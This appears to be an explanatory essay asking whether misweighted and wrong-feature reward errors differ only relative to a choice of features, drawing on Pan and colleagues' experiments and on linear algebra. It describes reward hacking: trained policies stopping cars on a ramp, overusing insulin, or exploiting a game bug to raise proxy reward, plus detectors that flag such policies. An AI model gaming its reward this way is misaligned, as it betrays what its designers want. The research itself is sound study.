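# Whether the difference between misweighted and wrong-feature reward errors depends on the choice of features

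## Rewards, features and the named types of error

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The formula for that number, the reward function, usually only approximates what its designers want, and researchers sort its faults into types. In a *misweighting*, the designer listed the right things but got their relative importance wrong. In a *wrong-feature error*, the designer measured the wrong things. It is hard to say whether the two really differ, or differ only relative to the list of things used to write the reward down.

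In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars merging from a ramp onto a busy highway, with a trained system driving the cars on the ramp. People on the road want short commutes, but the system was rewarded for high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway cars a little. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. This raised the average speed, because the highway cars no longer had to make room and far outnumbered the stopped cars. But it also lengthened the average commute, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

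Average speed and average trip time can both rise at once, as in this made-up example of ten cars on a 10-kilometre trip. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 50 km/h and each trip takes 12 minutes. If it waits on the ramp, the other nine travel at 60 km/h, and the average speed of the ten is 54 km/h while it waits. If it waits two hours and then travels at 60 km/h, the average trip takes 22 minutes.

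Pan and colleagues class this fault as a wrong-feature error because the reward uses speed instead of commute time. But the stopped car does count in the average, with a speed of zero, so one could instead say that the designers gave its standstill too little weight against nine small gains in speed.

### Rewards and policies

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines a reward function as a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The *true reward* is the one that expresses the designer's preferences. Those preferences are usually too complex to write down exactly, so the designer gives the system a *proxy reward* to maximize instead. Chess is an exception. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost position and 0 to every other position, which fully expresses the preferences of a player who only wants to win.

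A proxy reward can do harm even when it looks close to the true reward. In an example of Van Roy's, a system spends most of its time in an ordinary state with zero reward. It can pass through a middle state with a slightly negative reward to reach an end state with a very high reward, but it can reach the end state only rarely. The proxy matches the true reward everywhere except in the middle state, where it gives a twentieth of the end state's reward. The best behaviour under the proxy is then to stay in the middle state forever, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward.

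A *policy* is the system's rule for acting: for each state of the world, it fixes the probability of each available action. Designers compare policies by their *expected return*, which Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define in the standard way as

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as one now. The factor 1 − γ rescales the sum so that a policy earning a reward of 5 at every step has an expected return of 5.

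The system's learned preferences depend only on how the reward ranks policies. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the ranking. Van Roy makes this point in passing, but it matters a good deal for any claim that two rewards differ.

### Features and weights

Hardly anyone writes a reward outcome by outcome. Designers pick some measurable quantities, called *features*, multiply each by a number, its *weight*, and add up the results. With φ for the list of features and w for the list of weights, the reward of a state s is

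R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

This is a *linear* reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses one for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The features include the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup is. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), each feature is a Python function that turns a step of the system's behaviour into a number.

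A traffic reward might penalize two features, the average commute in minutes and the number of harsh accelerations per trip. Plan A gives 20 minutes and 6 accelerations, and plan B gives 24 minutes and 1 acceleration. If both weights are 1, plan B wins with a score of −25 to plan A's −26. Halving the weight on accelerations makes A win, with −23 to B's −24.5. Doubling both original weights gives −52 for A and −50 for B, so B still wins. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes this geometrically, treating the weights as the coordinates of an arrow whose direction matters but whose length does not. A misweighting is therefore an error in the ratios between weights.

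Requiring a reward to be linear in its features usually restricts the designer little, because the features can be as complicated as the designer likes. A designer who wants the penalty for braking to grow faster than the deceleration can use the square of the deceleration as a feature. Shi and Knox cite Ng and Russell, who argued in 2000 that linear rewards are generally sufficient for this reason. As a result, much of the reward's design lies in the choice of features rather than in the weights.

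The *span* of a list of features, as in linear algebra, is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights on them can produce. Commute time and acceleration span every possible trade-off between the two. If the gap to the car in front varies independently of both, no choice of weights on them will produce a reward for keeping a safe distance.

A *basis* is a list of features with no redundancy, so each reward in its span has exactly one set of weights. Waiting time, driving time and total trip time do not form a basis, because total time is waiting time plus driving time. A penalty of 1 per minute of total time is the same reward as a penalty of 1 per minute on both waiting and driving. Any two of the three features form a basis, and every pair has the same span, but the weights for the same reward change from pair to pair. Researchers switch bases for convenience, as Liu and colleagues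 do when they combine their features into new ones to make the algebra easier.

### Misweighting, wrong features and scope

In practice, people often choose features and weights at different stages, as in Shi and Knox's design process. For a driving task, the designer begins with loose aims, such as avoiding traffic and avoiding construction, and asks why each one matters. Both of these save time, which is measured as trip duration in seconds. Driving smoothly reduces passenger discomfort, which is measured by a passenger's satisfaction rating. The designer picks the terms of the reward from these measurements and fits the weights last, by asking people which of two trips they prefer. A mistake in the earlier steps gives the reward the wrong features, while a mistake in the last step gives it the wrong weights. The distinction therefore corresponds to different stages of design, whatever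 its mathematical status.

Pan and colleagues turned it into a classification with three types, and illustrated each with traffic.

- **Misweighting** occurs when proxy and true reward "capture the same desiderata, but differ on their relative importance". If people want short commutes and little acceleration (to cut carbon emissions), a proxy with too small a weight on acceleration penalizes emissions too little.
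- **Ontological misspecification**, their name for a wrong-feature error, occurs when the two rewards "use different desiderata to capture the same concept". A designer can express congestion as long commutes or as low speed, and these can come apart.
- **Scope misspecification** occurs when the proxy measures something over only part of the relevant domain, such as part of a road network or part of the day. A city that finds it too expensive to monitor speed on every road might monitor only the highways, and so push congestion onto local streets.

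The labels have stuck. Liu and colleagues still sort their test environments by them in 2026.

The word "ontological" covers several kinds of error, which plainer names help distinguish. *Substitution* replaces one term with another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the true reward gives a weight of 1 to commute time, 1 to acceleration and 0.1 to headway (the gap between cars), and the proxy keeps the same weights but replaces commute time with speed. *Omission* leaves a term out. In a simulated epidemic from Pan and colleagues, the proxy covers health and the economy but ignores the political cost of restrictions. *Addition* includes a term that should not count, such as a penalty for shooting in a video game where the designers really want points.

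Only substitution clearly fits the definition. Political cost is not another way of measuring health or the economy, so it is hard to see which "same concept" the epidemic proxy captures by different means. Omission and addition are also very similar to misweighting, because leaving a term out gives every outcome the same reward as keeping it with a weight of zero. For example, the candidate features for Merker and colleagues' robot include an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, all with a true weight of zero. If the robot starts to steer around the apple, it has put the wrong weight on a feature that both rewards share, but if the list had not included the apple, the same behaviour would count as having an extra feature. Scope errors can be treated similarly, since a city that monitors only highways has in effect put a weight of zero on its local streets.

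### How optimization breaks a proxy

These names describe how two reward formulas differ, but not what happens when a capable system strongly optimizes one of them. Designers normally accept a proxy because it correlated with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving, the *base policy*. Liu and colleagues, following a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, call it reward hacking when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation covers only the situations that the base policy visits, and elsewhere the proxy and the true reward can differ without limit.

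Researchers often call this failure Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it. They imagine a regulator who cannot act on the goal directly and so acts on a metric, for instance by allowing only states that score above a threshold.

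**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when the metric is the goal plus random error. Choosing high scores then also means choosing lucky errors, so the goal comes out lower than the metric suggests. A city that tries a hundred signal timings for a day each and keeps the fastest will probably keep one that had a lucky day. If true quality and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a timing that measured 10 minutes better than average is about 5 minutes better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

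**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection pushes the world into a region where the relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. The designer may have fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases, or the world may work differently at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design speed, so a rule that predicts damage from its readings will fail in the worst storms.

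**Causal Goodhart** occurs when a metric is correlated with the goal, but an intervention raises the metric through a causal path that bypasses the goal, or changes the link between them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a learned reward for chatbot answers. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a system can get more reward by writing longer answers that are no better.

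**Adversarial Goodhart** occurs when a second agent, with goals of its own, exploits the regulator's choice of metric. The agent may use any of the other mechanisms to do so. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and some people began to breed them.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe "(at least) four" mechanisms, which they say often occur together. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that these set in roughly in this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. The definitions don't tie misweighting to one of these mechanisms or wrong-feature errors to another, so finding any connection would take argument or experiment.

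### Two separate questions

One of two separate doubts about the labels is whether the type of an error is a fact about the proxy and the true reward at all. The apple example suggests that it may not be, since the same pair of rewards received different labels under two lists of features. But one list may be the right one, because of people's values or how the world works, and then there would be a fact about which type the error is.

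The other doubt is whether the labels are useful. An engineer told that a reward is misweighted will adjust the weights, and one told that it uses the wrong feature will look for something new to measure. That advice could be good even if the labels depend on the choice of features. The left bank of a river is the left one only because people agreed to face downstream, and the term still helps anyone steering a boat. The advice could also be bad even if the labels were objective, for instance if errors of the same type caused unrelated failures and needed unrelated repairs.

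## How nine published examples were labelled

The three labels come from a single experiment, in which Pan and colleagues studied how the effects of a faulty reward change as the system optimizing it becomes more capable. They built nine faulty rewards and sorted them into types to make them easier to interpret. They did not choose the nine cases to compare the types, which limits what the results can show about the types.

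### Four simulations and nine proxies

The experiment used four simulations in which a designer must balance several aims. In the traffic simulation, most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the trained system sets the acceleration of the rest. Its inputs cover only the cars it controls and the ones directly ahead of and behind them. The two road layouts are the highway merge described earlier and a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

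In the COVID simulation, the system sets social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day it can raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, which has five stages. It receives test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose simulation, the system decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth simulation is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

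For each of the nine proxies, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes on the proxy alone, then scored their policies on the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether the fall came with a phase transition, their term for a sudden change in behaviour at some threshold of size.

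| Simulation | Label | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighting | Penalizes health costs too little | No | No |
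| COVID | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Includes a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward, and four of those falls were sudden. In the COVID example whose proxy ignores political cost, the larger network learned to impose restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which was good for health and the economy. But it also meant strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which is politically costly.

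### Three kinds of error under one label

The four cases labelled "ontological" have different faults. Replacing commute time with speed fits the definition well because it is a plain substitution between two measures of the same concept, congestion.

In the COVID example, which is the omission described earlier, the proxy is a weighted sum of infections and the severity of social distancing, with no term for political cost. Suppose a designer lowers the weight on political cost to a half, a tenth and a thousandth of its true value, and finally to zero. The first three proxies are misweighted and the last is ontological, although the last two are almost the same reward.

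The Riverraid case is mainly an addition. The proxy rewards the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward is the game score. Destroying enemies earns points, so a shooting penalty is hardly another way to measure the score. Survival might be a rough substitute for points, so this proxy arguably contains two errors of different forms.

In the glucose case, the proxy is a risk score that reflects how likely the patient is to suffer an acute episode of low blood sugar. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money, including hospital visits and insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk more than smaller ones, but used so much more insulin that their treatment cost more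 overall.

This is a substitution, and it fits the definition if the shared concept is as broad as the quality of a treatment. It could also be called an omission, because the risk score roughly tracks the hospital part of the bill, so the proxy resembles the true reward without the insulin term. It is also not obvious which reward should count as the true one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the traffic, COVID and glucose simulations but swapped the roles in the glucose one. It made health the true reward and gave priority to the cost of insulin in the proxy.

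The only example labelled a scope error may also be a mixture. Its proxy measures speed near the merge, but the paper's table lists commute time and acceleration as the objective for the traffic cases. If that objective applies here, the proxy measures the wrong thing over too small an area.

### Counting the failures

The true reward fell in one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. Pan and colleagues don't conclude from this that misweightings are mild and wrong features dangerous, and their results give that conclusion little support.

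One problem is that there are only eight cases, leaving out the scope error. The true reward fell in four of them. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. There are 70 ways to assign four misweighting labels among eight cases, and in 34 of them the failures divide three to one or more unevenly between the two labels. The p-value is therefore 34/70, or about 0.49, which means that labels unrelated to the outcome would produce such a split about half the time. Only a perfect split, with no failures among the misweightings and four among the ontological errors, would have given a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

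The test also assumes that the eight cases were drawn at random from all possible reward errors, but the researchers made them up, and a different team could easily have picked four harmful misweightings.

The count also depends on the doubtful labels. If the COVID omission counts as a misweighting with a weight of zero, the failures become two of five misweightings and two of three ontological errors. If the glucose case also counts as a misweighting, because it leaves out the price of insulin, the failures become three of six and one of two, which makes the failure rates equal with the same experimental results.

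Some of the table's answers would also change with a different measure of capability. "No" means that the true reward did not fall as the networks grew, but Pan and colleagues also varied other things, including training time. When they trained a network for longer on a Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward at first rose with the proxy reward but eventually fell. This appears to be the same misweighting that the table lists as harmless. If it is counted as a failure, the totals become two failures among four misweightings and three among four ontological errors, with a p-value of 1.

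The other harmless Riverraid case also has an exception. Larger networks usually flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points from checkpoints even though they shot less. But some networks found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. This earned a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting, but the plane passed no checkpoints.

More cases alone would not solve the problem, because the experiment did not match the errors for size. A proxy is misweighted whether it gives acceleration half the correct weight or a thousandth of it, while replacing commute time with speed removes the original term entirely. If small misweightings do less harm than complete replacements, the reason could be their size rather than their type. A fairer comparison would match the errors on a common scale, such as how strongly each proxy correlates with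 the true reward under ordinary behaviour, before comparing the types.

The lane-change case is more informative than the totals because it alone refutes the claim that misweightings are always mild. Its proxy penalized the right feature too lightly, and the true reward still fell sharply when the network reached a threshold size.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true reward subtracts one point per minute of commuting and one per lane change, and the proxy is the same except that it subtracts only half a point per lane change. A small network learns to drive calmly, with a commute of 24 minutes and one lane change. This scores −25 on the true reward and −24.5 on the proxy. A larger network can weave through traffic, which takes 14 minutes and 20 lane changes. Weaving scores −24 on the proxy, so the larger network learns to weave, but it scores −34 on the true reward.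 Both networks had the same proxy, but its wrong weight did no harm until a network was skilled enough to weave.

### Correlations between proxy and true reward

Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies failed because they correlated weakly with the true reward. For a given network size, they took one policy from the first 1% of training and another from the point where the proxy reward was highest. They ran each policy 30 times and calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards across those runs.

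In most cases the correlation was clearly positive. It was lower for the trained policy than for the early one, but it was still high, and the true reward could fall anyway. The correlation was negative only in the merging case that used speed in place of commute time. A designer who checked the correlation on such runs could have caught that fault but would have missed others.

The correlation between the two rewards in a pair was somewhat related to the amount of reward hacking. Pairs with a very high correlation showed none, and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. Correlation is a matter of degree, so it can be measured without first deciding which type of error a proxy has. But this pattern rests on only a few pairs, and a single negative case can't show that wrong features tend to produce negative correlations.

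### Detecting bad policies

In real traffic or a real epidemic, people may not be able to observe the true reward often enough to notice it falling. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a program could spot bad policies without seeing the true reward. The program measures how much an unknown policy's actions differ from those of a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable.

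At each step of a run, the detector measures the distance between the two policies' action probabilities, using either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. It then summarizes the run by the mean or range of these distances. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50%.

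| Case | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Merge, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, ontological | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| COVID, ontological | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

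The detectors that use the mean did well on both misweightings and little better than chance, or worse, on both ontological errors. The detector that uses the range did best on the COVID case. This may be because misweighted policies behave slightly differently all the time, while policies trained on wrong features behave very differently at a few moments. The COVID policy might fit the second description, since it differs from the smaller network's policy mainly in when it tightens the rules.

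However, these scores come from very few policies. The misweighting on the merge has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which gives 21 pairs to rank, so each pair moves the score by almost five percentage points. The trusted policy's network also differed in size, with two layers of 96 units for the misweighting on the merge and one layer of four units for the ontological error on the same road. That difference alone could change the score of a detector that measures distance from the trusted policy.

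Pan and colleagues also report F-1 scores, which combine the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that are flagged. All three detectors reached a maximum of 0.824 on the misweighting on the merge, and their scores on the ontological error on the same road ranged from 0.583 to 0.842. Flagging every policy would also score 0.824 on the misweighting, because seven of its ten policies are problematic. On the ontological error, only seven of 23 policies are problematic, so flagging every policy would score 0.467, and all three detectors scored higher than that.

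Problematic policies were more common among the misweightings (16 of 22) than among the ontological errors (13 of 36). This reverses the pattern in the main results, but it is weak evidence about which type is worse. One of the researchers judged each policy by comparing its true reward with that of other policies, so a policy could count as problematic even if the true reward never fell as networks grew. That may have happened here, since one of the only two traffic misweightings in the main table, the acceleration case, caused no such fall. The benchmark also leaves out ambiguous policies.

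## One error under four descriptions

Some of the doubtful labels in Pan and colleagues' table come from loose definitions. But even with exact definitions, the same error gets a different label when the designer writes the rewards in different features. A simplified version of the highway merge shows this.

Let v be the average speed of the cars that start on the highway and u the average speed of the cars that start on the ramp, both in km/h. Suppose the designer cares equally about the two groups, so the true reward is R = v + u. The proxy covers only the highway cars, so P = v. If the ramp cars merge, v is 50 and u is 40. If they wait, v is 60 and u is 0. Merging therefore has the higher true reward (90 versus 60), but waiting has the higher proxy reward (60 versus 50).

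The types can be defined exactly by their weights. In an omission, a feature has a weight of zero in the proxy but not in the true reward, and in an addition the reverse is true. A substitution combines an omission with an addition. In a misweighting, the two rewards give non-zero weights to the same features but in different ratios. The table shows the weights of R and P under four lists of features.

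| Features | Weights of R | Weights of P | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| v and u | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | Omission, or scope error |
| v + u and v | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Substitution |
| v + u and −u | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Addition |
| v + 2u and v − 0.5u | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | Misweighting |

In the list (v, u), the proxy lacks a term for the ramp. In (v + u, v), the designer wanted high total speed and used highway speed instead. The next list includes the feature −u, which measures how slow the ramp cars are. Since P = (v + u) + (−u), the proxy is the true reward plus an unwanted bonus for slow ramp cars.

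In the last line, the true reward is 0.6(v + 2u) + 0.4(v − 0.5u) = v + 1.2u − 0.2u = v + u, and the proxy is 0.2(v + 2u) + 0.8(v − 0.5u) = v + 0.4u − 0.4u = v. Both rewards use both features, and the proxy's only error is weighting them 1 to 4 instead of 3 to 2.

All three of Pan and colleagues' labels therefore fit this one proxy: misweighting, ontological and scope.

### Why every policy keeps its scores

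The four lines describe the same two functions, so they give the same scores. Merging gives v + 2u a value of 130 and v − 0.5u a value of 30. The true reward for merging is therefore 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 30 = 90 and the proxy reward is 0.2 × 130 + 0.8 × 30 = 50, as before. Waiting gives both features a value of 60, so it scores 60 on both rewards.

This holds for every policy, including those that act at random or over many steps. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write a policy's expected return as

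J(π, R) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

The sum runs over all states s and actions a. F(s, a) is the policy's *visit count*, the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. (This version omits the factor 1 − γ, which only rescales the scores.) The visit counts depend on the policy and the environment. The reward enters only through its value at each state and action, so splitting that value into features and weights differently does not change the score.

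Any property defined by the scores alone is therefore the same under every description. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. R and P rank merging and waiting in strictly opposite orders, so they are hackable whether their difference is called an omission or a misweighting.

### Scope errors as zero weights

Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, so the true weights are (1, 1, 1). If the owner asks only for a clean attic, the proxy weights are (1, 0, 0). Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

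The proxy measures cleanliness in only part of the house. This scope error amounts to an omission, as it does for the city that monitors only its highways. The same is true of any measurement that sums over places or times, because the unmonitored part can be treated as a separate feature with a proxy weight of zero.

Zero weights don't always do harm. When the owner asks for a clean attic and bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy weights are (1, 1, 0). Skalse and colleagues show that this proxy is not hackable with respect to the true reward if a policy is a choice of which rooms to clean. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but it can't raise its proxy reward in a way that lowers the true one.

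Averages don't combine as simply as totals. Suppose a city has 100 cars, 80 on highways at 50 km/h and 20 on local streets at 30 km/h. A new policy moves 30 cars from the highways to local streets, after which the 50 cars on highways drive at 70 km/h and the 50 on local streets drive at 10 km/h. The average speed of all cars falls from 46 to 40 km/h.

The diversion has opposite effects on two proxies that measure only highway speeds. If the proxy adds up the speeds of the highway cars and gives local cars a weight of zero, the diversion lowers it from 4,000 to 3,500. If the proxy is the average highway speed, the diversion raises it from 50 to 70. The average divides by the number of cars on the highway, which the policy can change, so no weighting of the highway and local totals can reproduce it. Errors of this kind need separate treatment. The merge example avoids the problem by grouping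 cars according to where they started.

### The rule for converting weights

A change of units is the simplest change of features. If the designer measures the ramp speed in metres per second instead of km/h, every reading shrinks by a factor of 3.6. Weights always change inversely to features, so the weight on the speed must grow by the same factor to keep the reward the same.

When features mix, a matrix keeps track of the ingredients. Let φ be the old list of features and Aφ the new one, where each row of the matrix A shows how much of each old feature goes into one new feature. For the change from (v, u) to (v + 2u, v − 0.5u), the rows of A are (1, 2) and (1, −0.5). A must be invertible, which means that the new features contain enough information to recover the old ones. The new weights are then

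w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ w

Here A⁻¹ is the inverse of A, which turns the new features back into the old ones, and the T stands for the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. The rule follows from a single line of algebra, because inserting A⁻¹A changes nothing:

w·φ = wᵀφ = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = ((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Aφ)

In the example, the rows of A⁻¹ are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.4). If a = v + 2u and b = v − 0.5u, then v = 0.2a + 0.8b and u = 0.4a − 0.4b. The proxy is v, so its new weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The true reward is v + u, which equals 0.6a + 0.4b. The coefficients of a come from the first column of A⁻¹ and those of b from the second, which is why the transpose appears.

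### Any error can become any other

The strange features in the last line of the table are not a lucky find. Anyone who wants the weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8) can work backwards and solve two equations for the unknown features a and b:

0.6a + 0.4b = v + u

0.2a + 0.8b = v

The only solution is a = v + 2u and b = v − 0.5u. The same method works for any target weights, as long as the proxy's are not a multiple of the true reward's.

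In general, suppose two rewards R and P lie in the span of k features and are *linearly independent*, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. Then for any two linearly independent lists of k weights, some basis of the same span gives R the first list and P the second.

The proof uses two standard facts. The first is that any independent set can be extended to a basis (see the lecture slides *Every (f.g.) vector space has a basis*). We can therefore add rewards to R and P to form a basis of the span, and add lists of weights to the two target lists to form a basis of all lists of k numbers.

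The other fact, from the Dartmouth linear algebra text *Section 2.6 Bases*, is that a linear map can send the members of a basis anywhere, and where it sends them determines the whole map. So there is a linear map that sends R to its target weights, P to its own, and each added reward to a different one of the added lists. This map is invertible because it takes a basis to a basis. Now take as features the rewards that it sends to (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on. In those features, each reward's weights are the numbers that the map assigns to it, so R and P have their target weights.

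The same change of features works on the published examples. In the traffic proxy that replaces commute time with speed and keeps acceleration and headway, let c be the commute term and s the speed term. If the features are 2c − s and 1.5s − 0.5c instead of c and s, the commute term has weights (0.6, 0.4) and the speed term has weights (0.2, 0.8), while acceleration and headway keep theirs. The true reward and the proxy now use the same features with different weights, so a textbook case of substituting a wrong feature counts as misweighting.

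If every basis is allowed, the only fact about the error's type that doesn't depend on the choice of basis is whether the proxy P is a multiple of the true reward R. When it is, P's weights are that same multiple of R's weights in every basis. If the multiple is negative, P reverses every preference.

Even this test can mislead if the span includes constants. R and R + 1 rank all policies alike, but neither is a multiple of the other. If the feature list contained both, this harmless difference would look like a complete substitution.

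Even less about a single reward stays the same when the features change. The lecture notes *Matrix groups* include a proof that invertible matrices can carry any non-zero vector to any other. The designer can therefore make any non-zero reward a feature itself and give it the weights (1, 0, …, 0), so the number of features a reward uses depends on the choice of features.

### The same problem in learning rewards

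Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour also encounter this freedom to choose features. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) simulated an agent on a grid of 25 cells, including a home and a source of water. The true reward had two features, being at home and being at the water, and their weights drifted at random over 50 steps. Given the agent's policy, the researchers' method had to find both the features and the weights of a reward that explained the policy with as few features as possible.

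Part of the difficulty is that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. An agent that walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. Even after the method has fixed one reward function at each step, that function can be split into features and weights in different ways. The features could be "at home" and "at the water", or they could be "at either place" and the difference between the first two features. As Shehab and colleagues note, there are infinitely many valid bases, and each gives different weights.

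To compare their weights with the true ones, they had to line up their basis with the true features and then remove differences of shift and scale. After that, the weights matched well. They could line up the basis because they had built the simulation and knew its features. With a real person or animal, they could not have worked out from the behaviour which axes to line up with.

### Which changes to allow

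Few people would accept every invertible change as just a change of wording. A re-description is *admissible* if everyone agrees that it alters nothing of substance. The types of error depend on which changes count as admissible, and the table compares three possible answers.

| Admissible changes | What they preserve | What they can alter | Types of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering, and positive changes of unit | Zeros, signs, and the ratio of proxy weight to true weight on each feature | The angle between the two lists of weights | All four weight patterns stay distinct |
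| Rotations | The lengths of the lists of weights and the angle between them | Zeros, signs and ratios | Omission can become addition or misweighting |
| All invertible changes | Whether one reward is a multiple of the other, and which multiple | Zeros, signs, ratios and angles | None stays distinct |

A change of units multiplies the proxy weight and the true weight on a feature by the same number, so the ratio of proxy weight to true weight stays the same. In the list (v, u), the ratios are 1 and 0, and the zero marks an omission. In (v + 2u, v − 0.5u), the ratios are 1/3 and 2. This is a misweighting, which is exactly the case where all the ratios are non-zero but unequal. If only the units can change, then omission and misweighting are different errors.

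Changing a feature's sign does not change the ratios either. Shi and Knox's standard procedure assumes that more of each feature is better, so a designer would have to enter trip duration with a minus sign. That flips the sign of the weight on duration in both rewards, so the ratio between the two weights stays the same.

Although rotating a pair of speeds is odd, it preserves the lengths and angles that many methods measure, whereas a change of units can alter them. Shi and Knox scale each list of weights to length 1, which places it on a sphere, and narrow down its position to within a chosen tolerance. Merker and colleagues limit the list's length to at most 1. The true weights (1, 1) and the proxy weights (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart. If the ramp speed is in metres per second, the true weights become (1, 3.6) and the angle is about 74 degrees. The same tolerance on the sphere therefore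 permits different errors depending on the units.

Rotating the features by 45 degrees gives (v − u)/√2 and (v + u)/√2. The true reward then has weights of 0 and about 1.41, and the proxy has about 0.71 on both, so the omission becomes an addition. Rotating the original features by 20 degrees gives weights of about 0.60 and 1.28 for the true reward and 0.94 and 0.34 for the proxy, which is a misweighting. No rotation of these two features can produce the clean substitution in the first table, because rotation keeps the angle between the two weight vectors at 45 degrees. The substitution needs weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), or multiples of them, which are 90 degrees apart.

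### A test from measurement theory

Measurement theory, which studies how numbers represent quantities such as mass and temperature, has a test for claims that depend on a choice of scale. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, compares the claim that the sun's mass is greater than 10⁶, with no unit given, to the claim that it is at least ten times the earth's. A physicist would call the second claim true without asking about units, but could not judge the first without knowing the unit. Suppes concludes that a claim is empirically meaningful only if the appropriate transformations of its numbers never change whether it is true.

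The appropriate transformations depend on how people obtained the numbers. Masses come from comparing and combining objects, and multiplying every mass by the same positive number preserves the results of both. Temperatures in degrees allow more transformations because people also choose the zero point. The term "admissible" comes from this tradition. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, a 1996 paper, uses it for changes between equally legitimate representations and gives the example of inches and centimetres.

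Suppes also gives an example of a claim that looks sensible but fails. A psychologist gives a test whose scores only rank people, and proposes that whoever has the higher ratio of score to age also has the higher IQ. A child of 7 scores 3 and a child of 12 scores 7, so the older child is ahead, with 7/12 against 3/7. But because only the order of the scores matters, the younger child's score could equally be 6, which is still below 7. The younger child would then be ahead, with 6/7 against 7/12. Whether the two children are a counterexample to the hypothesis therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

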